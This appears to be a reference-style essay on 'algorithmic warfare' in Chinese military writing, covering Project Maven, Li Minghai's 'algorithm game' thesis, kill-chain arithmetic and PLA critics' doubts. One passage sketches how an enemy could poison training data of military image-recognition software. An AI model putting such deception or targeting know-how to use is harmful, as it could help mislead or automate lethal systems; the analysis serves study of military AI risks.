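# "Algorithmic warfare" in Chinese military thought and the claim that superior algorithms decide wars

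## What "algorithmic warfare" means and how Chinese officers took up the term

Algorithmic warfare (算法战) is war in which a main source of combat power is software that processes data, makes predictions, and recommends or makes decisions. Since the late 2010s, writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, have argued that the side with the better algorithms will win future wars.

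An algorithm is a set of instructions that turns an input into an output. For example, one algorithm might turn video into a list of vehicles, and another might turn that list into a proposed order of attack. Many of the algorithms discussed here learn their rules from examples, so programmers don't have to write them. Chinese authors have coined several phrases using the word "algorithm", and translators do not always distinguish them.

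| Chinese | English | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 算法战 | Algorithmic warfare | War in which such software is a main source of combat power |
| 算法优势 | Algorithm superiority | Having algorithms that turn battlefield data into correct decisions faster or better than the enemy's |
| 算法制胜 | Winning by algorithms | The thesis that algorithm superiority determines who wins |
| 算法博弈 | Algorithm game | A contest in which each side uses algorithms to out-predict and outplay the other |
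| 信息化战争 | Informatized war | Present-day war, which runs on networks, sensors and precision weapons |
| 智能化战争 | Intelligentized war | The form of war that the PLA expects next, with AI as central as information technology is now |

### Project Maven

The Pentagon used the English phrase in the name of its Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, also called Project Maven. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, founded the team on 26 April 2017 with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017).

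Work's immediate problem was that American drones in the campaign against Islamic State recorded more video than analysts could watch, and he wanted software to take over some of the watching. In the memorandum, he told the team to label data, obtain or write algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The first algorithms were meant to detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst. They had no part in choosing targets or planning operations.

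The reasoning behind the team was broader than its first task. *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2017) described a belief that a qualitative edge in war would increasingly depend on algorithmic systems. The team was then still waiting for Congress to transfer $70 million. By December 2017, its software was in use on the battlefield, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Maven has since become much closer to what the term "algorithmic warfare" suggests. The Daily Tribune (2026) describes a real-time command system, with the contractor Palantir in the leading role, that maps whole battlefields and suggests responses.

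### The forms of war

Before Maven existed, Chinese officers already had a theory of war that could accommodate algorithms. PLA theorists divide military history into successive "forms of war" (战争形态), which they distinguish chiefly by the technology of the main weapons. According to an article in PLA Daily (2019), the PLA's official newspaper, a new form requires a change in the kind of equipment, the organisation of forces and the way they fight. The change in equipment is decisive and leads to the other two. The article lists four forms so far: war with blades, war with firearms, mechanized war and informatized war.

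Mechanized war is fought with tanks, aircraft and warships. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, explains the shift from mechanized to informatized war using a 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's think tank for strategy and doctrine. According to the textbook, mechanized forces win by using materials and energy to destroy people and equipment, while informatized forces rely on information to run efficient joint operations and paralyse the enemy's chain of command, for instance through cyberattack.

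The next stage in the series is intelligentized war. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), an early American study of the Chinese sources, reports that the PLA expects AI to be as integral to intelligentized war as information technology is to war today. Kania quotes Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of the PLA's informatization department, who saw making networks intelligent as the third stage of one long process, after digitising and networking. The earlier stages had left the PLA with more data than it could use, a problem much like the one Work had with drone video. In its 2015 defence white paper the Chinese government described war as moving towards informatization. In the 2019 edition it added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon".

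PLA authors disagree about how sharply AI will change warfare. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University compare AI to gunpowder and the steam engine. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College, writing in March 2018, called intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war. Iida attributes the disagreement to different guesses about how fast AI will improve. The disagreement also affects how plausible it is that superior algorithms decide wars. Algorithms might outweigh sensors, missiles and communications if AI changes warfare as much as gunpowder did, but those systems will still decide a great deal if AI is a refinement of the existing network.

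### The OODA loop and the kill chain

A better algorithm is mainly supposed to save time. In a single strike, for example, a drone films a vehicle under some trees, and an analyst identifies it as a missile launcher, not a lorry. A commander decides to use an aircraft that is already nearby, the aircraft attacks, and the drone films what is left. The American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd called this cycle the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act.

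The enemy also has a loop. Suppose the launcher's crew can notice the drone, decide to move and drive off in eight minutes, while the attackers need ten. The bombs then hit empty ground, however good they are. The faster side keeps changing the situation before the slower side can act on it.

The loop describes how a commander keeps up with an opponent. A kill chain divides the same events into the steps needed to destroy one target: find it, identify it, track it, assign a weapon, strike, and check the result. Maven's first algorithms worked on the early steps of both, where someone has to look at the video and say what is in it.

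Chinese authors constantly refer to the OODA loop. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) wrote that a cycle took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and that drones in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh fighting struck almost as soon as they detected a target. These look more like kill-chain times, from detection to strike, than like Boyd's full loop, which also includes the slower work of understanding what the enemy is doing. Still, they show why the authors care about software, since a staff officer reading a screen becomes the slowest part of the process once the interval falls to minutes.

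An article in PLA Daily (11 February 2020) contrasts informatized operations, which keep "the human in the loop", with intelligentized operations, which put "data in the loop". It concludes that the PLA must build advantages in data, computing power and algorithms and apply them at every step from observation to action.

### What the PLA learned from American programmes

There is good evidence of American influence here, though it concerns programmes older than Maven. Kania reports that PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy of the mid-2010s to restore the American military lead through AI, robotics, autonomous systems and big data. Work was its best-known advocate. The PLA had fallen behind in the previous round of military technology and feared a second "generational gap". PLA writers later listed much the same uses of AI as the Americans did: unmanned weapons,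 support for command decisions, and ways to extend human stamina and skill.

They also wrote several close analyses of Deep Green, a mid-2000s project of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its software was meant to help a commander during a battle by generating possible courses of action, evaluating them and estimating the effect of each decision. The aim, in a phrase Kania quotes, was to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle".

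The third influence was AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in the spring of 2016. The PLA held high-level seminars on the result, and one Chinese commentary that Kania cites likened the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander. Influential PLA strategists concluded from the match that a machine could do the kind of analysis and planning that war requires.

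Maven fits poorly with this list because its first algorithms recognised objects, whereas Deep Green and AlphaGo were about choosing moves against an opponent, which is what the Chinese articles on algorithms mostly discuss. The term "algorithmic warfare" may come from Maven, but the idea is much closer to Deep Green and AlphaGo.

### How the phrase entered Chinese writing

Iida's survey of the Chinese debate includes an early and clear statement of the thesis. In 2018, Li Fenglei and colleagues at the Third Institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state arms maker, predicted in the journal *Unmanned Systems Technology* that machines would do the fighting at the front, that a network would link the dispersed platforms, and that superiority in the controlling algorithms would be the key to victory or defeat. Their term was 算法致胜, which sounds exactly like 算法制胜 and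 means practically the same thing. Iida translates it as "game of algorithms", which is easy to confuse with 算法博弈, a different expression.

Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the National Defense University, brought the term "algorithm game" (算法博弈) into the military debate in early 2019, in articles on how AI changes the way wars are won. Wang and Dotson, in *算法博弈對共軍戰爭控制之影響* (2019), an analysis of those articles, published in Chinese translation, point out that Li did not coin the term. It comes from algorithmic game theory rather than from the Pentagon. This academic field combines computer science, game theory and behavioural economics to study strategic choices among competing players.

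It is an inference that the term 算法战 itself came from Maven. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, observe that Chinese theorists often use "algorithmic warfare" for war that depends on humans and machines working together. They call this "an interesting parallel" to Work's phrasing, but cite no Chinese article that takes the term from the American team. An article from 2017 or 2018 that did so would settle the question, and one may well exist, given how closely Chinese researchers read what the Pentagon publishes.

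Chinese officers probably borrowed the term from the United States, though this is unproven. The timing and wording both suggest it. A 2017 US Department of Defense news story listed "winning wars with computer algorithms" among the topics its intelligence officials had been discussing in public, and 算法制胜 is close to a literal translation of that phrase. But PLA authors freely coin names for new kinds of war (Kania records "light warfare", for lasers and other directed-energy weapons), and a writer who already believed in AlphaGo's lesson could have come up with 算法战 independently.

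Publications from the PLA's research institutions do not establish where the Chinese phrase started. Yuan Yun and colleagues at AMS wrote in PLA Daily in April 2019 about how much command authority to hand to machines, but under the heading of intelligentized command rather than algorithmic warfare. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's main technical university, systematically reviewed American strategy, project funding and research output in *The development status of U.S. military artificial intelligence technology*. The study shows that NUDT watches American military AI, but it came seven years after Maven began, too late to be evidence of the phrase's origin.

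The term "intelligentized war" was not translated from Maven's vocabulary. In *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Kania (2017) described the PLA's path to "intelligentized" warfare to a US congressional commission on 23 February 2017, two months before Work signed the memorandum. The two terms also differ in scope. "Intelligentized war" refers to a whole historical stage, with its own weapons, organisation and methods, while "algorithmic warfare" singles out algorithms and implies a claim about how much they matter.

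Some later writers have merged the two terms. *India and China in an Era of Algorithmic Warfare*, published by the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies, an Indian think tank, says the PLA uses "intelligentized warfare" as its name for the ultimate form of algorithmic warfare, and cites page 12 of Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*. That page defines intelligentized war by the role of AI in it and does not mention algorithmic warfare. The Indian author equated the two terms, which makes a contested thesis about algorithms look like the PLA's official view of the future.

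### Who writes the articles, and what they count for

Much of the debate took place in PLA Daily, on a page called "Military Forum" (军事论坛) that runs short essays under standing column titles. One column title, in the issue of 7 May (PLA Daily, 2020), translates roughly as "contending views", and the same page carried a warning about the dangers of military AI. The nearest Western equivalent is an opinion page in a service journal, but PLA Daily belongs to the armed forces of a ruling party.

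The authors are mostly teachers and researchers. Iida's footnotes list people from the National Defense University, which educates senior officers, from AMS, and from the infantry, armoured and naval academies. Engineers from state defence companies also wrote in technical journals. Some had a stake in the ideas they promoted. Li Fenglei's group, which forecast that unmanned systems would become the main fighting force, worked for a missile company. Kania expected the PLA's services to invoke intelligentization when competing for money.

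Chinese writing on the subject tends to be prophetic. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?* quotes a July 2018 PLA Daily article about a kind of war that will "break through traditional time and space limits of cognition". Foreign analysts have had to work largely from such material. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by the American research organisation CNA, is based on 52 Chinese articles published between October 2017 and December 2020.

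Bassler and Noon call these writings "not authoritative", and in 2021 they found that the PLA had not yet adopted even a definition of intelligentization. Kania wrote in 2017 that authoritative AMS texts alluded to the concept, but that the PLA had no agreed theory of AI in war. An essay on the forum page is therefore good evidence of what a colonel or a lecturer may argue in public, but weak evidence of what the Central Military Commission, the PLA's high command, has decided. Iida found that authors disagreed over how fast AI would change war and how much control humans should keep, but apparently found none who thought AI's impact would be small.

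## The case that superior algorithms decide wars

Li Minghai, the senior colonel who brought the term "algorithm game" into the military debate, made the boldest case that superior algorithms decide wars. He was then deputy director of a centre for war and crisis response at the PLA's National Defense University. He published his argument in PLA Daily in January 2019, under a title that translates as "Where has the winning mechanism of intelligentized war changed?", and returned to it in a magazine article the next month.

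In an earlier Global Times column, *用智能化应对网络空间战* ("Meeting cyberspace war with intelligentization"), Li had called the United States the front-runner in intelligentized war and warned that a military that misjudged the direction of technology risked falling a generation behind. He wanted the PLA to "overtake on the bend", a Chinese expression for passing a leader where the road turns. His thesis fits that hope, because if algorithms decide wars, a military that is behind in ships, aircraft or combat experience can still win by getting ahead in software.

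### From data to victory

Li starts from "systems confrontation" (体系对抗), the PLA's view of modern war as a contest between whole networks of forces, in which a single ship or tank matters less than its links to everything else. He predicts that systems confrontation will give way to the algorithm game, and that algorithm superiority will 主导 ("lead" or "dominate") superiority in war.

Li's argument has four steps. The first is that algorithms turn data into a picture of the battlefield. In the passages that The Washington Times (2019) translated, Li blames part of the "fog" of battle on data that nobody can process in time, and he expects the side with better algorithms to clear that fog. Maven began with the same problem, because drone video was going unwatched.

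Software then uses this picture to forecast what the enemy will do. Given the locations and past movements of the enemy's fuel and bridging units, for example, it might estimate where the enemy will attack. The forecast is supposed to lead to better and faster decisions. Li expected "digital staff officers" to take over some of the planning, and quantum computers to produce new plans so quickly that the enemy's deployments would always be out of date. The final result is supposed to be victory "before the battle starts".

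This phrase echoes Sun Tzu's remark that a victorious army wins first and then seeks battle. Li still expected victory to involve force, with earlier warning and faster decisions allowing "pre-emptive attacks" that would defeat the enemy before it fought back.

The first step is the most convincing, but it covers only the fog that comes from unread data. Algorithms can do much less about a submarine that no sensor has heard or an order that the enemy commander has not yet given. The later steps are more speculative. Brent Eastwood, who analysed the article for the Jamestown Foundation, called Li's ideas aspirational. For example, Li described a "cloud brain" that would connect combat units to a shared intelligent network, but Eastwood found no concrete steps towards building one.

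Li also wanted a great deal of hardware. He expected machines to do most of the fighting. He imagined beetle-sized drones that could recognise a soldier's face, and masses of robots with more destructive power than a nuclear explosion.

### The algorithm game

An old Chinese story shows how the weaker side might win by making a better choice. Wang Dongnan retold it in PLA Daily in February 2020 to argue that commanders should test their plans before a battle. Tian Ji, a general, races three horses against the king's three. Each of his horses is slower than the king's horse of the same grade but faster than the king's horse one grade below. If he matches the horses by grade, he loses all three races. His adviser Sun Bin tells him to run his worst horse against the king's best, his best against the king's second and his second against the king's worst, and Tian Ji loses one race and wins two.

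Tian Ji can run his horses in six orders, and only one of them wins. Sun Bin can pick it because he knows which horse the king will run in each race. If the king shuffled his horses at random, any order Tian Ji chose would win the match one time in six. A correct prediction therefore raises Tian Ji's chance of winning from one in six to certainty, with the same horses. Li expected algorithms to give this kind of advantage.

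The king's good reply, however, is to shuffle, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Wang and Dotson mention An Bo, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who discussed in 2017 how algorithmic game theory could help a state protect infrastructure and patrol its borders. A patrol on a fixed timetable is easy to avoid, so a good algorithm varies the timing.

In the algorithm game, each side has to predict the other while staying unpredictable itself. This weakens Li's picture of one side foreseeing the whole battle. Still, armies cannot shuffle as freely as the king. A tank column needs roads, bridges and fuel, so it has few sensible routes, and good software might search them all.

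The term remained in use after Li's two articles. In a Taiwanese naval journal article, *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」* ("On the transformation of Chinese Communist wargaming"), Chang Chih-wei writes that the PLA now builds its wargames around data and the algorithm game. According to Chang, Chinese decision software can fill in missing information about a battle, which would threaten Taiwan's practice of preserving its forces by hiding them. Inferring hidden positions in a wargame is easier than finding real launchers under trees, but Chang's concern shows how useful the prediction step would be if it worked.

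### Using prediction to control a war

The Jamestown Foundation published Wang and Dotson's English-language analysis, *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, on 19 April 2019. It connects Li's idea to "war control", a concept in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative AMS book. War control means regulating the intensity and scope of fighting precisely enough for the war to serve the state's policy.

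According to the AMS book, a war must not threaten the country's survival, cause crises at home and abroad at the same time, do fundamental damage to the economy, or keep the country from its development goals. PLA strategists seem to think that escalating within these limits is safe and effective, according to Wang and Dotson. Commanders would control their own forces and strike the enemy's weapons and information systems to limit how it could respond.

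The theory depends on knowing how the enemy will react, so Western critics have long considered it overconfident. Wang and Dotson think that strategists like Li see AI as a solution, because a commander could raise or lower the violence as needed if software could forecast the enemy's response to each step.

A forecast can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Predicting where a brigade will go is hard, but the brigade has a limited number of roads to choose from. Predicting whether a government will back down or retaliate after losing a ship is harder, because the decision rests with a few politicians in a situation they have never faced, and there are almost no comparable cases to learn from. The danger is that a commander who trusts such a forecast may escalate when a more doubtful commander would stop.

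Wang and Dotson knew of no formal PLA doctrine that had adopted Li's proposals. They did not treat the proposals as official thinking, though Li's position and choice of publications suggested that such ideas were circulating among the people who work on doctrine. They also doubted whether commanders would hand decisions over to computers.

Two civilian scholars in Beijing, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), expected AI to have a stabilizing effect. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), they argued that AI strengthens great powers' conventional deterrence and does not change nuclear stability. They did not claim that software could steer an enemy's decisions.

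### The robot assault in Syria

As an example, Li wrote that in late 2015 Russian forces in Syria attacked an Islamic State position with six tracked robots, four wheeled robots and a drone, killing 70 fighters. He called it the first battle fought mainly by robots.

The battle almost certainly never happened. Three years before Li's article, Bellingcat's *Were Russian Combat Robots Used in Syria?* (2016) traced the story to a post on Maxpark, a Russian social network, on 20 December 2015. The post's author had no evident connection with either army. A popular Russian blog copied the post on 24 December, and the Kremlin-funded outlet Sputnik published a tidied version the next day.

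A real Syrian offensive had taken place a few days earlier on the hill in Latakia province named in the post. But a Syrian television broadcast from the hill showed no robots, and local reports put the dead at between 20 and just over 25. Bellingcat also found that the original post's pictures of the robots came from training exercises, and one that seemed to show the fighting came from a broadcast about the conflict between Saudi Arabia and Yemen. Popular Science's *Russia's War Robots Are Less Than They Appear* also concluded that the battle described in the post almost certainly did not take place, but it relied on Bellingcat's work, so it is not independent confirmation.

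The example would be weak even if it were true. In the Russian story, operators controlled the robots from a command post, so the victory would show the value of remote-controlled weapons but almost nothing about whose algorithms were better.

### Data, speed and the kill chain

Later writers in PLA Daily made more practical versions of the argument. In a February 2020 article on putting "data in the loop", Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng described four advantages that a military has to build together.

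Chinese proponents of algorithmic warfare began with data because they thought the first contest would be for control of it. Satellites, drones, underwater sensors and electronic surveillance would feed a common store, and machines would do most of the sorting that people do now. Computing power would connect these scattered records, matching, for example, a radio signal and a blurred photograph to the same ship. Decision algorithms would look for patterns that a staff officer would miss, and improve by training on simulated battles. Weapons would receive the resulting routes and strike plans before launch or in flight, and correct their aim as the target moved.

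The purpose was to trap the enemy in the first half of the OODA loop, observing and orienting but never deciding. Li Wei and Zhao's claim is more modest than Li Minghai's, since they wrote that any advantage must ultimately appear in the weapons.

An article in PLA Daily (18 March 2021) applied similar reasoning to precision strikes on the most important targets. Image recognition and data mining would identify the core of the enemy's command system and predict where a target was going. A small strike could then have a large effect, because algorithms would help choose the target whose loss would do the most harm. The article still called for combining the software with human judgement, and gave as an example the American search for Osama bin Laden, which it credited to big-data analysis. American accounts give most of the credit to intelligence officers who traced bin Laden's courier.

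The best-known argument is about speed. Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu gave figures in PLA Daily (18 May 2021) for a decision cycle that shrank from days to minutes between 1991 and 2003. They concluded from these figures that a "window of advantage" now closes almost as soon as it opens, and that a commander who relies only on experience will be too slow.

Those figures are better evidence for the importance of speed than of algorithms. Nearly all the reduction had happened by 2003, when machine learning had little role in combat. Better networks, satellite guidance and drones are more likely causes. The series also includes Afghanistan, where fast strikes did not decide the war, since the United States left in 2021 with the Taliban back in power.

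Ma Jing and colleagues (2024), most of them at the China Ship Research and Development Academy, took an approach closer to engineering. In *Analysis of the Winning Mechanism of Algorithmic Warfare from the Perspective of Kill Chain*, they looked for the source of algorithmic warfare's advantage in the six links of the kill chain, from finding a target to checking the damage. They acknowledged that decision algorithms are hard to train and apply, and proposed a framework for training them to "close" the chain, which means completing all six links without a break.

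Software that improves every link in the chain helps an attack more than a program that perfects only one. Suppose an attack has six links, each link works 90% of the time, and one failure ruins the attack. The attack then succeeds 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Making one link perfect raises this to only 59%, while improving all six to 95% raises it to 74%.

The same arithmetic limits what algorithms can do. If the enemy's defences stop half the missiles, the attack cannot succeed more than half the time, even with perfect software in the other five links.

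The case is strong in electronic warfare. Older systems may need hours to analyse an unfamiliar radar signal, while AI systems need seconds, according to an article that People's Daily republished in January 2026 and that Chinascope summarised in English in *People's Daily: AI Revolutionizes Electronic Warfare*. An aircraft under threat from a new radar cannot wait hours. The article described algorithms as becoming decisive in combat, but put equal weight on resilience, such as spare communication links and mobile monitoring stations.

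### The analogy with Go

Go helps explain why prediction became so central to the Chinese argument. More than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol in March 2016, according to Gabriele de Seta, who studies Chinese AI. According to an analysis for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, the program's success helped persuade the Chinese government to give AI strong state support. Wang and Dotson record a longer form of Li Minghai's term, 算法棋局博弈, which also refers to a board game (棋局).

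AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. In each position it picked out promising moves, looked ahead at possible replies, and chose the move that seemed most likely to win. This process of assessing the board, forecasting and choosing is close to Li's steps. A strong human player loses to the program without quite seeing where the game went wrong.

In Go, both players see every stone and know the legal moves and what counts as winning. The commander in war that Li Shihua and his colleagues describe in PLA Daily, by contrast, has incomplete intelligence, uncertain boundaries to the conflict and unclear rules of engagement. An enemy can also bring in an ally halfway through, attack the computer's power supply, or change its war aims.

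War's lack of fixed rules weakens the analogy with games more than its hidden information does. Since 2016, programs have beaten top professionals at poker and at the computer game StarCraft II, where players cannot see everything the opponent has. A computer can simulate poker exactly, so a program can learn by playing millions of hands. A program cannot practise on real wars over Taiwan. It can practise in a simulated war, but it will learn the designers' assumptions about missiles, morale and the enemy, including their mistakes.

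The comparison with Go works best for small, repeated contests that depend mostly on physics, such as assigning interceptors to incoming missiles. It gets worse as the decision gets larger, and deciding whether to start a war or how to end one is very different from playing Go.

Some PLA thinkers expect that commanders will have to rely on machines. Kania reports that they predict a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human thought to keep up. If one side lets machines choose targets in a second, an enemy whose officers need a minute is under pressure to do the same. The quality of command would then depend in large part on the quality of the software.

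But this argument uses "decide" in a different sense. Machines might make most of the decisions in a battle without determining who wins it. If both sides have equally fast software, the result will again depend on how many missiles each side has, how deep its defences are and how well it can replace losses.

### What "decide" could mean

The Chinese slogan 算法制胜, "winning by algorithms", leaves the strength of the claim open. 制胜 means to secure victory, and Chinese writers can use it for anything that contributes a great deal to winning. There are at least three ways to understand the thesis:

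- **Enough to win:** the side with better algorithms wins, even if its other forces are weaker.
- **Tipping the balance:** better algorithms settle a contest between forces that are otherwise closely matched.
- **Necessary:** a military without good algorithms will lose, but one that has them may lose too.

Sun Bin's advice could win Tian Ji's race only because Tian Ji's horses were just a little slower than the king's. If the king's worst horse had been faster than Tian Ji's best, the advice would have been worthless.

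Each reading also needs different evidence. Showing that algorithms are enough to win would require a clearly weaker force that won because of its software. Showing that they tip the balance would require two similar forces with a large difference in software. Showing that they are necessary would require a well-armed force that lost because it had none. The texts differ in which of these claims they support.

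| Text | Role of algorithms | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Li Minghai, January 2019 | Predict the battle and bring victory before it starts | Enough to win |
| Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng, PLA Daily, February 2020 | One of four advantages, alongside data, computing power and weapons control | Necessary |
| Jia and Wang, 2020 | Speed up the decision cycle and improve existing networked forces | Tipping the balance |
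| PLA Daily, March 2021 | Help people to find and choose targets for precision weapons | Necessary |
| Li Shihua and colleagues, PLA Daily, May 2021 | Help commanders to use brief openings, in a war that also depends on missiles and air defence | Tipping the balance |
| Ma and colleagues, 2024 | Connect the six links of the kill chain | Necessary |
| People's Daily republication, in Chinascope, January 2026 | Win contests in electronic warfare, together with resilient networks | Necessary |

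Some of these placements are judgements, because none of the writers separates the three claims. Jia and Wang come closest to a definite position. They describe current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules, and they expect it to produce "informatized war based on intelligent units", a better version of the present kind of war. Michael Dahm, an American analyst writing for War on the Rocks, likewise reads PLA thinking on AI as an extension of systems confrontation. In his reading, missiles, ships and communications still matter, and algorithms are important because they help a commander use them well.

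## Chinese doubts that algorithms can decide a war alone

The Chinese critics doubt that military AI software will work as promised in battle, or that it can make up for a military's other weaknesses. Hardly any of them think it is useless, and most want the PLA to have more of it. PLA Daily, which printed Li Minghai's forecast of victory "before the battle starts", has also printed many of these doubts.

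### Good in the laboratory, poor in the field

Zeng Zilin and Zheng Zhengbing wrote in PLA Daily on 11 June 2026 that models that score very well in the laboratory often adapt badly, lose stability and resist jamming poorly in realistic exercises. They called this 水土不服, the Chinese expression for falling ill from the food and water of an unfamiliar place.

These programs can fail in conditions their training did not cover. Engineers might train one to recognise missile launchers from sharp photographs taken in good weather. If the launcher in an exercise stands under netting in the rain, and jamming has broken up the picture, the program may label it a lorry with high confidence. Laboratory tests would not reveal this weakness if the test photographs were as clear as the training ones.

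Zeng and Zheng put the failures down to a difference in aims. Researchers want the best score under ideal conditions, while engineers need something that fits the other equipment and keeps working. They proposed four remedies:

- **Common standards.** The PLA should set the same data formats, communication protocols and equipment interfaces for all its forces. A program cannot easily combine reports from a radar and a drone that record time and position differently.
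- **Purpose-built algorithms.** Developers should start from a combat task, train on examples of enemy deception and jamming, and let officers trace the program's reasoning. Large models would stay in the rear to work out how the whole battle might develop. Front-line equipment would run small ones, which engineers can make by training a small model to imitate a large one, storing its numbers less precisely, or cutting out parts that contribute little.
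- **Testing under extreme conditions.** Most current tests use simple interference and weak opposition. Testers should cut communications, cause equipment faults, disguise targets and work in bad weather.
- **Fast updating.** Routine adjustments should need fewer approvals, so that researchers can quickly correct a fault found in the field, check the correction in an exercise and send it to the troops.

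The last two remedies conflict because each update changes the program that the testers approved. An adjustment that helps the program in fog may make it perform worse in snow. Zeng and Zheng would speed up approval only for routine changes, which is a sensible compromise, but even a small change to a learned model can have unexpected effects. They also wrote that military algorithms need "zero fault tolerance", a standard that no program trained on examples can meet.

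A July 2026 PLA Daily report, republished by China's national radio broadcaster, CNR (2026), describes similar problems in one unit. The unit's "digital staff officer" (数智参谋) is a team of young engineers, whereas Li Minghai used a similar phrase for planning software. During an exercise, too much data overloaded a command system, and the engineers had to rework it. They rejected ready-made large models because combat data are secret, then found that their own model misinterpreted military terms. A supply program gave unrealistic advice until the engineers went into the field with the troops. When a target-recognition system failed in another exercise, they fixed it on the spot with a new algorithm.

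This is a publicity piece, so it is weak evidence that the repaired systems now work well. Its account of the failures is more believable because they closely match Zeng and Zheng's complaints, although it may exaggerate the problems to make the engineers look clever. The repairs depended on having skilled people close to the troops, and there might be too few of them in a large war.

A comment printed with the report nevertheless treats the episode as support for winning by algorithms. It says victory will depend less on how much data a military has than on having safe, precise and efficient algorithms to use it. Another PLA Daily article, *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* ("How to learn war from war in the intelligent age", November 2026), goes further, describing combat systems that would learn, reorganise and update themselves during a war. On this view, early failures matter little if a side's systems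 learn from them faster than the enemy's. But the systems would have to learn by fighting, and a navy may lose too many ships before its software has learned enough.

### Predicting a battle

Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang wrote in PLA Daily on 7 May 2020 that computer wargames often predict results badly. They attributed some errors to false data or poor models, which people can correct, and others to the randomness of war, which better engineering cannot remove. Because of this randomness, even the average of many runs may be far from what happens.

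For example, suppose a convoy loses one ship in half the simulated crossings and nine in the other half. The average loss is five ships, so a commander who plans for the average will prepare for a result that no simulation produced.

Hu and Wang wanted officers to use wargames to understand a problem and find weak points in a plan. Computers would calculate things like movement and energy use, and people would make the command decisions. Hu and Wang noted that the most famous wargames, such as Japan's games before Pearl Harbor and Midway, did not use computers. Midway is an odd example for them, because there human judgement dismissed a useful warning from the game. According to later Japanese accounts, a senior officer overruled an umpire who had declared two Japanese carriers sunk, and Japan then lost four in the battle.

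A supporter of algorithmic warfare can reply that software is useful if it picks the option with the better odds, even when it cannot foresee the result. A good poker player wins over many hands this way without knowing the next card. This is a good defence of using algorithms, but anyone who makes it has to abandon Li's idea of winning before the battle starts. A country may also fight a major war only once, so it cannot count on luck evening out.

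### Poisoned data

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned on the same page of PLA Daily that algorithms that learn from large amounts of data remain fragile when some of the data are "poisonous". Data poisoning means slipping false or misleading examples into a program's training data.

An enemy could mislead an image-recognition program without breaking into a computer. If it knows that satellites are photographing its exercises, it might paint a white stripe on every fuel lorry but on none of its missile launchers. A program trained on those pictures may learn to classify striped vehicles as harmless, so the enemy could disguise its launchers by painting stripes on them when war begins.

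Another article in PLA Daily (1 April 2021) gives a historical example of deception by data. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area as to Normandy, bombed twice as many targets there and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs. A program that took this activity as a sign of where the Allies would land would have rated Calais twice as likely as Normandy, and more data of the same kind would only have increased its confidence in the wrong answer.

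The article predicts that such deception will spread from people to machines and continue in peacetime. It recommends collecting data from several sources and checking them repeatedly. This helps only if the enemy has not fooled every source, which the Allies tried to do to Germany in 1944.

Software might have noticed inconsistencies that the Germans missed when the Allies deceived them. Supporters can also say that deceiving the enemy's programs is the point of the algorithm game. But copying makes a machine's mistake more dangerous, because a thousand copies of one program may all misread the same vehicle in the same way at once, which a thousand officers are unlikely to do.

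### The pull towards striking first

Xu and Yang also feared the competition over military AI, which they compared to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's safest choice leaves both worse off. Two great powers might both prefer to wait until AI is reliable, but each worries that the other may get ahead, so both field systems they do not fully trust.

Xu and Yang imagined a fully automated war in which AI immediately finds targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and plans fast, precise strikes on them. The other side would have very little time to respond, so each government would have a reason to attack before it lost its own weapons, even if it did not want a war.

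Unmanned weapons add to the risk of war. An underwater drone on a scouting mission may be mistaken for the start of an attack, and leaders may be more willing to fight when few of their own soldiers will die. Xu and Yang also expected software to be harder to control than most military technology, because commercial firms keep improving it and terrorists could obtain it.

None of this contradicts Li Minghai's thesis. The better algorithms are at finding and destroying an enemy's weapons, the more tempting it is to strike first, and Li wanted "pre-emptive attacks". Supporters can argue that better warning would give leaders more time, or that China cannot safely stay out of the race alone, which is the prisoner's dilemma again.

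### Organization and judgement

An October 2026 article in PLA Daily, *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), denies that a technical lead automatically becomes fighting ability. According to the article, muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when organization, tactics and command also changed.

Tanks show how much a weapon's effect can depend on organisation and tactics. In May 1940, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour. The Germans concentrated theirs in armoured divisions and equipped them with radios, and France fell in six weeks. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern less well. They needed bombers, missiles and a system of command, but they made great powers more cautious with far less change in tactics.

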